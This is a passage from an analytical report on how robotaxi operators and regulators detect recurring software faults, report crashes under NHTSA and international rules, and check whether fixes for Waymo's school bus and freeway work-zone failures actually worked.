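*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) gives three reasons why such searches are difficult. Wording matters, because "passing" and "overtaking" may mean different things. The recorded movements contain errors, including objects the sensors or software missed. Some situations also show up only in images. Missed objects are the biggest problem here, because if the car never registered the tail lift, a search of its own list of objects will not find it. AutoMine also uses an AI model that examines the camera images, and that model could find the tail lift if it does not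 have the same weakness.

Suppose the search shows that cars passed 4,000 lowered lifts in the eight weeks and planned a path through the lift 120 times without harm, and that cars running the previous release did so 20 times in the same number of passes. The new release then makes the wrong decision about six times as often, and engineers know this from 140 harmless events instead of a handful of collisions.

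They also have to recount past and present incidents using the new definition. The expected count of one in the table assumes that a search of the 40 weeks before the release found five incidents at lowered lifts, and that weekly mileage has not changed since. Nobody was recording tail lifts then, so the search may have missed some. If it found only half, the expected count should be two, and the score falls from 5.75 to 2.6, which is below the threshold.

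### What public records can show

Outsiders have no logs, so published attempts at grouping mostly rely on short written reports. Khan and colleagues examined 14,778 reports of disengagements from test drives in California in 2022 and 2023. Only about 4% of the descriptions were distinct, because companies reused the same phrases. The researchers sorted the reports into seven categories (six for functions of the driving system and one for outside factors) and 38 finer attributes. They acknowledge that these are generally not root causes.

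The categories are too broad to isolate a fault. In 2023, all 1,980 reports in the prediction category had the same attribute, a wrong estimate of what other road users would do. Six extra reports from one fault would be unnoticeable in that total. Each category's share of reports also depends on which companies file reports and how they word them. Planning problems fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to about 9% in 2023, while some companies joined or left and others changed their wording.

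Khan and colleagues also tested whether a language model could sort the reports. For each report from 2023, they gave it 40 similar examples from 2022, and it chose the right category for 95% of the reports. Accuracy was 74% when each distinct description counted only once. The lower figure is the better guide to accuracy on new faults, which are likely to produce descriptions that nobody has written before.

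Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026), in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, grouped 555 crashes involving vehicles from Waymo and Cruise, a former robotaxi operator, by the order of events. They coded each crash narrative as a sequence of events from a list of 52. They measured the difference between two sequences as the smallest number of changes needed to turn one into the other, counting an added or deleted event as one change and a replaced event as two. A clustering program then grouped the crashes around typical examples. Thirteen clusters gave the best separation, but one was a catch-all in which the most common sequence covered only 8% of its crashes.

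This measure would not group the tail-lift incidents together. "Car goes straight, car hits object" and "car slows down, other vehicle hits car" differ by four, the maximum for two sequences of two events. They are the most typical sequences in two of the 13 clusters.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, classified 322 Californian crashes using NHTSA's list of 36 pre-crash scenarios, which describe how the vehicles were moving just before impact. They found 24 of the scenarios. The most common, with 105 crashes, was one vehicle hitting a stopped vehicle from behind. Their program assigned the right scenario in 98.1% of cases, but they had revised its rules repeatedly on the same crashes, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They also analysed the causes of 15 junction crashes, but only for the human drivers, because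 the reports do not show how the automated car reached its decisions.

An automatic method that discovers its own categories might do better with richer data. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) tested such a method on 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. The cars in the videos had human drivers, because no failure logs from automated vehicles were public.

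Written narratives can still suggest triggers. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that narratives contain information on severity that the coded fields lack. Andriola and colleagues noticed that in many crashes where another vehicle hit a slowing robotaxi from behind, the robotaxi had stopped for a passenger, which may mean that it chose a poor place to stop. The operator could test this hypothesis.

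But a narrative rarely explains why the software acted as it did. In the tail-lift example, the reports on the two rear-end collisions would probably record only that the car braked and another vehicle hit it from behind. An outsider might connect the two cars that hit a lift but never learn of the other four.

### Tracing incidents to the same code

Engineers can tell that incidents with different outcomes share a cause if they trace them to the same faulty code. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a system that tries to trace single failures in Baidu's Apollo software to the code responsible.

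One bug shows how far a symptom can be from the fault that causes it. A car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle instead of overtaking it because of an error in a filter inside the prediction module, which has over 29,000 lines of code. The filter discarded valid predicted paths for nearby vehicles, so the software selected a wrong path and predicted that the other vehicle would get in the way. The same error could presumably cause hard braking or a bad lane change in another situation.

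HINT first converts the recording into a timeline and an overhead view of the scene, and looks for the module whose wrong output isn't explained by a wrong input. For each task in that module, it then compares the documented behaviour with what the code does. One AI agent reads only the documentation and another only the code, so neither description influences the other.

The researchers tested HINT on 63 faults they had planted and nine real bugs from Apollo's history. Given no information about which module was faulty, it ranked the right class (a unit of related code) among its top five candidates for 67% of the planted faults and seven of the nine real bugs (78%). Claude Code, a general coding agent, found five of the nine. With so few real bugs, the 95% interval for HINT's success rate on them runs from about 40% to 97%.

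The test also left out many of the faults that matter most in the field. Every failure followed the faulty behaviour within five seconds, and none began in perception. Zheng and colleagues assume each failure has one main faulty module, and kept only failures they could reproduce. HINT also needs readable code and documentation, so it does not suit end-to-end systems. Incidents in a learned model are more likely to come from the same gap in the training data than from the same faulty function, and such a gap is harder to find.

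### Groups that appear by chance

The engineers got the idea of a tail-lift category from the six tail-lift incidents. The test assumes that they chose the category before seeing the data, so the score of 5.75 overstates the evidence.

Suppose a reviewer records 20 yes-or-no attributes of every incident, such as rain, a nearby truck or a left turn. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of them. If each combination occurs on average in one incident every eight weeks, the chance that a particular one occurs in six or more in that time is about 1 in 1,700. Across all 1,140, however, the reviewer should expect about 0.7 combinations to occur that often, even if the software has no fault.

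The study of pre-crash scenarios used 322 crashes to generate 342,153 candidate rules linking circumstances to crash types. Some of the strongest rules, which the study kept, matched at most seven crashes, and in all of those the vehicle in front had stopped. Judging by the published figures, this was true of about 56% of the crashes compared, so seven crashes picked at random would all be of that type 1.7% of the time. A search through hundreds of thousands of rules would probably turn up many such coincidences.

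The most reliable safeguard is to write the definition down and test it on incidents that were not used to form it. The engineers could wait another eight weeks and accept the group only if they see at least four more incidents at tail lifts. The chance of seeing four or more is 2% if the first six were a coincidence and the true average is one in eight weeks, and 85% if the true average is six.

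Engineers can test the hypothesis sooner on older logs than by waiting for new incidents, and waiting leaves the fault on the road. The harmless cases in those logs are suitable because the engineers formed the hypothesis from the incidents alone. A coincidence among six incidents would not make the cars plan paths through tail lifts six times as often. Engineers could also form the hypothesis on half of the incidents and test it on the other half, but six incidents are too few to divide.

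If the operator has no fresh data, it can require stronger evidence the more definitions it has tried. When one incident is expected, four are enough at the 5% level for a definition chosen in advance, but the best of 1,140 definitions needs eight. The six tail-lift incidents would not meet that threshold, so the case for a shared cause would depend on the replays and the harmless events.

Reviewers can also distort the count unintentionally. A reviewer who already believes in the tail-lift fault may look harder for a lift in incidents after the release than in those before it, so whoever labels the incidents should not know which release the car was running. The definition has to stay fixed during the test. If the engineers widen it to "any truck with something behind it" to include a seventh incident, they have a new hypothesis and need new data to test it.

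## Who receives incident data, and how soon

An operator can search its own logs for a fault, but regulators and the public mostly learn what the law requires the operator to report. In the United States, that is mainly crashes, and a minor crash may be reported as late as six weeks after it happens.

### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), runs from 16 June 2025 until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

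A company has five calendar days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. If the car has an ADS, the same deadline applies when any vehicle involved is towed away. Less serious ADS crashes go into a report due on the 15th of the following month, which gives the company between 15 and 45 days, or slightly longer if the 15th is a weekend or holiday. These include crashes with more than $1,000 of expected damage, and those with less damage if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

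The time limit for reporting starts when the company has "notice" of a crash. A news story or a customer's complaint counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wants reports while the evidence is fresh. A late, incomplete or false report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day.

A crash must involve a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A company must also report a collision between two other vehicles if its automated car contributed by braking or swerving. But if a car enters a closed freeway lane and touches nothing, there is no crash to report. The table applies the current rule to all cases in the field record, including those that predate the rule.

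| Case | Report required? | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, 11 December 2023 | Yes, because the cars hit another vehicle | 16 January 2024 |
| Gates and chains, 16 collisions | Yes, if there was any damage | Usually the 15th of the month after each collision |
| Officer's hand signals, 8 May 2026 | Yes | 13 May if the crash met the five-day criteria, otherwise 15 June |
| Freeway work zones, 13 entries | No | |
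| San Francisco stoppage, nearly 1,600 long stops | No | |
| School buses, 12 citations | No | |

The order would have missed the largest bursts, and its deadlines are too long for a report to interrupt any burst. In the towed-pickup case, a report would have been due four days after Waymo finished updating its cars, although Waymo told NHTSA much sooner.

Scattered collisions are easier to find this way, because each one adds a report to a public database. But NHTSA expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, and Waymo's gate and chain collisions came at about eight a year, so an outsider would have to find and connect roughly one report in 700. A company may ask NHTSA to keep only three fields confidential, which are the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was within its permitted operating conditions. Those are the fields an outsider most needs to link incidents to a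 common cause. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, an essay by Aleksandar Bauranov in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Tesla's narratives in the database are redacted.

The $1,000 threshold removes more evidence. Of the six tail-lift incidents described earlier, only the two in which a car hit the lift would certainly require reports. The two rear-end collisions would require them only if they were costly or serious, and the swerve and the blocked street would not. NHTSA designed the threshold to filter out many collisions in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. That makes sense for ordinary parking bumps, but after a mass stoppage it would also exclude minor collisions with stalled robotaxis.

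The recall duty also covers faults that have not caused a crash. Federal rules give a manufacturer five working days to notify NHTSA, counted from when it decides that a defect is safety-related, not from the first incident. Waymo decided to recall its cars over collisions with gates and chains about 29 months after the first listed collision.

### California, the United Nations, Britain and China

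California has required more reports than NHTSA does now. Teoh and colleagues note that from 2014 it required companies testing driverless cars to report collisions with any amount of property damage, which brought in many reports of trivial contacts. A 2024 state law lets police, starting in July 2026, issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notices create a record of violations that don't involve collisions, but only of those an officer knows about. California's regulators can also demand data after a major event. San Francisco officials could count the long stops during the 2025 power cut because they had Waymo's data.

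The broadest reporting duties are in two sets of rules that a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026. One, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

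Under the draft UN regulation, manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An annex lists these occurrences, which include failures to meet the regulation's own driving requirements, and the accompanying guidance provides templates for short-term and periodic reports. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules, so an illegal pass of a school bus would probably be reportable even if nobody was hurt. If so, reports under the UN rules could reveal both a burst of incidents without collisions and a run of scattered violations.

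How well they do so will depend on definitions that governments are still disputing. Before the vote, China asked the drafters to delete "collision" as an example of failing the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or not the car's fault, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In October, Britain called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent, and the European Commission proposed measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, according to papers that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The Commission also wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for "fleet-level failures", which would apply directly to mass stoppages. In March 2027, governments may adopt the guidance on interpreting the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

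The rules do not apply yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption. The global technical regulation takes effect in a country only through that country's own process. A government may adopt all of it, part of it or, if it gives its reasons in writing, none (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

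In Britain, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, recommended in 2022 that a regulator monitor automated vehicles in use. The regulator would have a legal duty to measure their safety against a published standard and to publish its findings. It could also collect company data to compare automated with conventional vehicles. That comparison would require some measure of exposure, such as miles driven. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds on the Law Commissions' work.

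Perren and colleagues designed a reporting scheme for shuttles while the law was still in preparation. It would require manufacturers to report immediately both severe events and any event showing that their safety case no longer held. The regulator could then learn of a burst of faults even if no collision had occurred. For example, if the safety case assumes that cars stay out of closed lanes, five entries into closed lanes in one day would disprove that assumption. The regulator would have to find scattered faults in the periodic reports. The scheme depends on manufacturers recognising that their own safety case has failed, and Perren and colleagues suggest criminal prosecution for companies that mislead the regulator.

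China's new safety standard for automated driving will be mandatory, but on 9 July 2026 it was still a draft awaiting approval, according to 凤凰网科技. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China told a UN working party in January that its national rules build on the draft global regulation with more detailed provisions. The Chinese rules may therefore include monitoring duties similar to those in the global draft.

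### Detection from outside

The school bus fault became public through cameras that Waymo did not control, and a media report prompted NHTSA's inquiry. NHTSA lists media reports and consumer complaints among the sources it uses to decide whether to investigate, so they can trigger an investigation even when the company does not have to report the event.

The school district in Austin could count 19 passes because it received recordings from school bus cameras on many streets. One video would have shown only a single failure, and a parent who saw one of the passes would have had no way of knowing about the other 18.

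Bus cameras also provide a rough measure of exposure that does not depend on the operator. Suppose 200 buses with cameras run 20 school days a month, or 4,000 bus-days, and record eight illegal passes by robotaxis one month and one the next. The rate has fallen from 2 to 0.25 per 1,000 bus-days. The district could notice this drop without knowing how far the robotaxis drove, but it would still have to ask whether the operator had withdrawn cars from the city or changed their routes.

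Riders and police can notice faults that don't lead to a crash report. In May 2026, for example, a passenger described a ride through a freeway construction zone. But an empty car has no rider to report a fault, and police see only what happens where they are posted or called.

Video counts are also hard to interpret over time. After a television report about school buses, more people will film robotaxis near school buses and more editors will want the footage, so the number of videos may rise in a month when the number of illegal passes falls. Videos are better for finding a fault than for judging how common it is.

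### The dispute over sharing more

In spring 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on keeping the General Order for another three years. Most of the fourteen it received supported the order but proposed changes. The requests included near-miss reports, fleet mileage and independent checks of what companies submit. NHTSA declined them all for now, but it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will reopen the question of whether to adopt them.

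One argument for wider sharing is that outsiders could find faults that a company has missed or does not want to publicise. In October 2023, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's crash report left out the dragging, which supports this argument. NHTSA nevertheless rejected mandatory verification of crash reports because it would delay them, and pointed out that it checks them against police reports, news and complaints.

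The other main argument is that outsiders could compare companies. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because the United States has no national requirement to report mileage and other operators publish little or none. Without mileage, an outsider cannot tell whether a doubling of crashes comes from a fault or from twice as much driving. Outsiders also cannot run most of the sequential tests for scattered faults, because those tests need an expected count.

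NHTSA replies that the order is an early-warning mechanism for defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. If a crash looks suspicious, the agency can request mileage in a follow-up investigation. This works for crashes serious or strange enough to attract attention, but much less well for a fault whose incidents are scattered, because each one may look ordinary and a higher incident rate may be the only reason to investigate.

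NHTSA's strongest reason for refusing near-miss reports is the work they would create for companies. The agency estimates that each crash report takes two hours of work by engineers, managers and a lawyer, and that the whole order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry group, was among those that questioned such estimates. It also asked NHTSA to allow five business days instead of five calendar days for reporting serious crashes, but NHTSA refused.

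If companies had to write a report on every near miss, and near misses were 50 times as common as reportable ADS crashes, the work would take about 540,000 hours a year, or 28 times the current total. By contrast, if each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report ADS crashes spent two hours a month reporting its mileage, the total would rise by only about 8%. Burden is therefore a good argument against requiring individual near-miss reports but a weak one against requiring mileage. The burden of automatic monthly counts of violations or hard braking would probably fall between the two.

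The European Commission is more interested than NHTSA in such counts. In another of the October papers, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, it tested two measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a US study of human drivers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These scores are weaker support for such counts than they seem, because vehicles about to collide are almost always close together. They do not show that a rise in close gaps one month predicts more crashes the next.

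Confidentiality protects companies that fear revealing their designs to competitors and, in some cases, the privacy of people in crashes. Virginia's and Texas's transportation departments, IIHS and Consumer Reports raised concerns about how much of the data is public or whether anyone can verify it. NHTSA answered that federal law prevents it from giving protected information to third parties, including state governments. The European Commission has proposed confidentiality rules as part of its plans for sharing monitoring data. European authorities could also share more with one another. For an older category of lane-keeping systems, GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal that would give approval authorities 14 days to enter remedial action in a common database.

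Raw counts can also mislead the public. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records in NHTSA's database for July 2021 to December 2024. They removed updates and duplicates, such as crashes reported by both Cruise and its owner General Motors, which left 977 separate incidents. Excluding those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without an actual crash left 736. They judged that 22% of these, or about 160, were possibly serious enough to report to the police. Anyone who compared the original 1,692 with human drivers' police-reported crashes would have overstated the robotaxis' crash numbers about tenfold.

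The 2025 version of the order removed much of the duplication by requiring only one company to report each crash, unless another has different information, though NHTSA warns that some duplicates may remain. Readers can misread crash data, and withholding mileage increases that risk. For example, Waymo accounts for a large share of California's automated-vehicle crashes, but that means little to a reader who does not know how much of the driving Waymo did.

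### Learning from aviation

Issues in Science and Technology uses aviation as its model because a serious failure at one airline leads to changes at all of them. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators found that ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disengaged and the pilots had held the plane in a stall. Regulators then required airline pilots around the world to train for stalls at high altitude, and Airbus replaced the speed sensors on all its A330 and A340 aircraft.

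Robotaxi companies have no comparable system for sharing incident data. Eight months after the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it and scraped five parked vehicles. The two companies' software was different, but both cars moved after a collision when they should have stayed still.

Bauranov proposes that Congress let NHTSA issue safety directives to every operator, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. A directive would describe the dangerous behaviour and set a deadline. Each company would have to test for the behaviour and show that it had solved the problem, but could choose its own solution. NHTSA would also develop common categories for incidents, collect reports of emergency braking, remote takeovers and sensor failures, and commission independent public analyses of some serious events.

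Directives would help small operators most. Waymo provides more than 95% of US robotaxi rides, so data from the others would add little to what it already knows about rare triggers. A company with 10 million miles could learn from Waymo's 270 million which situations to test before its own cars encounter them. A directive about coned-off freeway lanes, for example, would require other companies to check whether their software has the same fault.

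Aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs, is only a partial model for robotaxis. It works because pilots and controllers can admit mistakes without punishment. A robotaxi records its mistakes automatically, so the obstacle is the company's interest in keeping the recordings private. Protection from penalties might persuade companies to share near misses with an independent body. But if those reports were confidential, they would not help journalists, school districts and researchers find faults themselves.

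NHTSA would also need staff to read the additional reports. It already expects 9,574 submissions a year, or about 38 every working day, under the General Order, including those for driver-assistance systems. According to Bauranov, the agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

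## Checking that a fix worked

After an operator updates its software to fix a fault, it has to detect whether the fault is still there. A period without incidents may mean that the update removed the fault, but it may also mean that the cars encountered its trigger less often or that the fleet was lucky.

### How long a quiet period has to last

In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, calculated that Waymo cars were illegally passing the district's stopped buses 1.5 times a week. This matches the dates in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025), which reports 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, a period of about 12.5 weeks.

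If violations occur independently and the rate stays at 1.5 a week, the chance of two clean weeks is e^(−3), or about 5%. Two clean weeks are therefore fairly good evidence of some improvement, but not of a large one, because a fix that only halved the rate would still produce them 22% of the time.

A tenfold reduction would bring the rate to 0.15 a week. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate at 95% confidence takes 3/0.15, or 20 weeks without a violation. Each violation during that time lengthens the wait.

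| Violations since the fix | Weeks to show the rate has at least halved | Weeks to show a fivefold cut | Weeks to show a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 21 | 42 |

A fix that cut the violation rate exactly tenfold would have only a 5% chance of producing 20 weeks without a violation. To have an even chance, it would need to cut the rate about 43-fold. One violation in that time therefore does not prove that the fix failed.

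The starting rate is uncertain too. Nineteen violations in 12.5 weeks are consistent with a true average of 0.9 to 2.4 a week, and at 0.9 a week, two weeks without a violation would happen by chance about 16% of the time. Operators also tend to act just after an unusually bad spell, so the count would probably fall somewhat even if the fix did nothing.

Weeks without school buses provide no evidence that a fix worked. If the district closes for a week at Thanksgiving, two at Christmas and one in spring, a period of 20 school weeks that begins on 17 November will end at the start of May. A fix installed in early June could go ten weeks without a recorded failure because hardly any school buses were running.

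Counting encounters instead of weeks solves this problem. Waymo's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, according to its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Suppose the fleet has 5,000 encounters a week, 1,000 of them in Austin. Twenty clean weeks in Austin then cover 20,000 encounters, which the whole fleet would collect in four weeks. If the fault behaves the same way everywhere, Waymo can get an answer in a fifth of the time the school district needs.

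### School buses after the November 2025 update

Waymo installed its fix for the school bus fault between 5 and 17 November 2025. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the district in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. The district objected that five violations had occurred after that letter. These are weak evidence against the fix because they happened by 14 November, when some cars did not yet have the new software.

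Later violations are harder to explain away. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation by 1 December. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and the NTSB mentions another on 14 January. That makes six in about six school weeks, compared with nine expected at the autumn rate.

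If the fix had made no difference, the chance of a count of six or fewer would be 21%, so Austin's count alone could not confirm Waymo's statement in January that it had seen "material improvement". The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo had gone further a month earlier, saying it believed the updates made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That could be true even if the cars still passed buses illegally, because human drivers often do so too. Austin issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers over roughly the same months.

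Another violation followed on 25 March 2026, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, states that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the remedy. The agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

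Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is consistent with the later incidents if they happened between November and March, or if some of them drew no citation. Assuming a school calendar like the previous year's, about 21 school weeks passed between the March violation and the query. That is just long enough to show a tenfold reduction in Austin, if Waymo's statement is complete and its cars met as many buses as before. Something that changed around March would then explain the improvement, since violations had continued for four months after the November update. The assumption about buses is the weak point, because Waymo may have changed its cars' routes or hours.

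NHTSA's "majority" is also a count of incidents, not a rate. About 13 school weeks passed between the start of term and 17 November 2025, and about 36 between then and the query. The fleet's weekly mileage also roughly doubled from the 2 million miles that NHTSA (2025) estimated in October 2025. If the agency's incidents cover the whole period and encounters grew with mileage, the fleet met roughly four times as many stopped buses after the fix as before it. Equal numbers of incidents in the two periods would then mean that the rate per encounter fell by about 75%.

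The calculation needs the actual counts, but NHTSA has marked them confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The agency may know of many cases that the public does not. If it counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must also have counted at least 20 later ones, but press reports from Austin and Atlanta account for only about ten.

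### Freeway lanes after the June 2026 update

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026 with the work-zone update. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which cites Waymo's recall filing 26E086, the cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

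Eleven incidents in 40 days is not far below the spring's 13 in 38 days. But the fleet had grown and was driving on more freeways. Service reached Austin's freeways in September, and Engadget reports that Waymo also expanded in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August. So the rate per freeway mile probably fell, but not by enough. A tenfold cut in the spring rate would have left about 1.3 incidents between 1 October and 6 November, instead of eight.

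On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and one that had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A DMV spokesperson dated these events to 5 and 6 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. In its filing, Waymo dated three entries to 9 November, so either two groups of three cars entered closed lanes that week or one of the dates is wrong.

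The DMV announced the ban on 17 November and said the new incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. CBS News reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before it considers lifting the ban. Waymo can still test on the freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, and filed the recall on 19 November without a remedy.

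The ban came up to 41 days after the first of the autumn incidents. An operator should respond much faster to a fault that it believes it has fixed, because it then expects almost no incidents. It should review the fix immediately after one entry into a closed lane, and restore the old restriction after a second within a week or so.

### Why incidents continue after a fix

If a behaviour recurs after a fix, the software may have a second fault that causes it, the fix may not cover all the conditions that trigger the original fault, or a later release may have reintroduced the behaviour. An operator needs to know which, because each requires different work.

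The evidence mostly supports a second cause for the school bus incidents. Cars running the recalled software stopped or began to stop for a bus, then moved off again because the software judged that they were in the way. On 12 January 2026, a car stopped correctly and prompted a remote employee to say whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the recalled fault could not have prevented the car from passing the bus.

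Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, told School Transportation News that some Waymo cars passed a bus without stopping first, which differs from the recalled behaviour. Atlanta's count of violations starts in May 2025, three months before the faulty release. According to Waymo's recall filing, its engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of passes, which implies that some had happened before. After the fix, Waymo and the Austin district collected data on different light patterns, so Waymo may have suspected that its cars misread some buses' lights.

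On freeways, it seems more likely that the fix was too narrow. Cars again entered closed lanes in the Bay Area even though the June update targeted this mistake. The Straits Times reports that Waymo said the remaining problem arises in unusual circumstances, which would be consistent with a fix that handled typical closures but not all of them. The attempt to pass the Highway Patrol involved no work zone and may have a different cause.

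The timing is the best argument that a later release was responsible. Waymo's filing lists no incidents in the 14 weeks between the return to freeways and 1 October. At a constant rate, the chance of all 11 incidents falling in the last 40 of the 138 days is under 1%, even if they came from only four separate occasions. But public evidence cannot settle whether a later release was responsible, because 1 October may only be when Waymo's review began, and the cars' exposure changed when they started using new freeways.

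### Comparing one release with another

Operators can compare how often two releases make the same mistake per encounter. Suppose the old release passed stopped buses illegally 12 times in 10,000 encounters and the new one did so three times in 10,000. If the releases were equally good, each of the 15 illegal passes would be equally likely to come from either, like a coin toss. The chance of three or fewer heads in 15 tosses is 1.8%, so the new release is very probably better.

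If a fix has no effect, the chance that any given pass came from the new release equals that release's share of all encounters. After only 2,500 encounters, that share would be a fifth, so there would be a 7% chance (0.8^12) that the new release had no passes and the old release had all 12.

The season, new cities and changes in traffic also affect a comparison of the months before and after an update. Running both releases at once in the same places avoids this, but it leaves a known fault on the road. If half of Austin's cars kept the faulty release and illegally passed 0.75 stopped school buses a week between them, it would take nearly seven weeks on average to collect the five passes needed for 95% confidence, even if the other half made none. That is too long to let the passes continue for the sake of a cleaner comparison.

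Counting harmless errors shows sooner whether a fix worked. In the earlier tail-lift example, cars with the faulty release planned a path through a lowered lift 15 times a week without hitting it. A tenfold reduction would leave 1.5 a week, so two weeks with no such errors would be enough to show a reduction that large.

### Re-running old incidents as tests

Engineers can replay the recorded incidents on a new release before any car receives it. They should first check that the old release fails in the replay. If it doesn't, the replay does not reproduce the fault, and a pass by the new release is not evidence that the fix worked. They can then keep the recordings as permanent tests, so that if a later release brings the fault back, it fails before it reaches the road.

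These tests often miss that a fix is too narrow, because engineers usually design the fix around the same recordings. Setting some incidents aside until the fix is finished helps, as does varying the others, for example by changing the spacing of the cones or the time of day.

Replays could also show why Waymo's freeway incidents resumed. If the June release fails on the October recordings, the fix was too narrow. If the June release passes and the October release fails, a change made between them caused the failure. If both pass, the replay is probably missing a condition that mattered on the road. For the school bus case of 12 January, the replay would have to include the remote employee's wrong answer, since a simulated employee who always answers correctly would hide the problem.

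Staged tests with real vehicles have a similar limit. In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to Hafezizadeh. If a car makes the mistake in one encounter out of 500, it has only an 18% chance of making it at least once in a session of 100 encounters.

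### Choosing which tests to run after an update

A large collection of tests may take too long to run before every update. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) presents CRISP, a method for deciding which simulated tests to run first and which to skip. It uses the margin by which the software passed each test before the update. If a car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front, a test in which the gap shrank to 21 metres runs before one in which the car stayed 60 metres back. Engineers can save more time by running just one test from a group of vehicles that behave alike.

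Researchers tried CRISP on driver-assistance software that keeps a safe distance and stays in lane. Their 224 tests covered seven vehicle models and 22 road scenarios and took about 59 hours to run. Across five simulated updates, CRISP found failing tests better than a random order or an established method did. On average, it could save up to about 3.3 hours while still finding 78.8% of the failing tests. For some updates, it saved about four hours and found 95.6%.

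Running the tests most likely to fail first has no drawback, but skipping the rest is a poor choice for a safety fix if it means missing a fifth of the failures to save a few hours. CRISP also works best when an update is small and the tests closest to failing before it are still the closest afterwards. Waymo's August 2025 release would probably have broken that assumption. Before the release, a car waiting for a school bus stayed stopped, so a test of that behavior would have passed by a comfortable margin and been placed near the end of the queue.

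### How far evidence from an old version carries over

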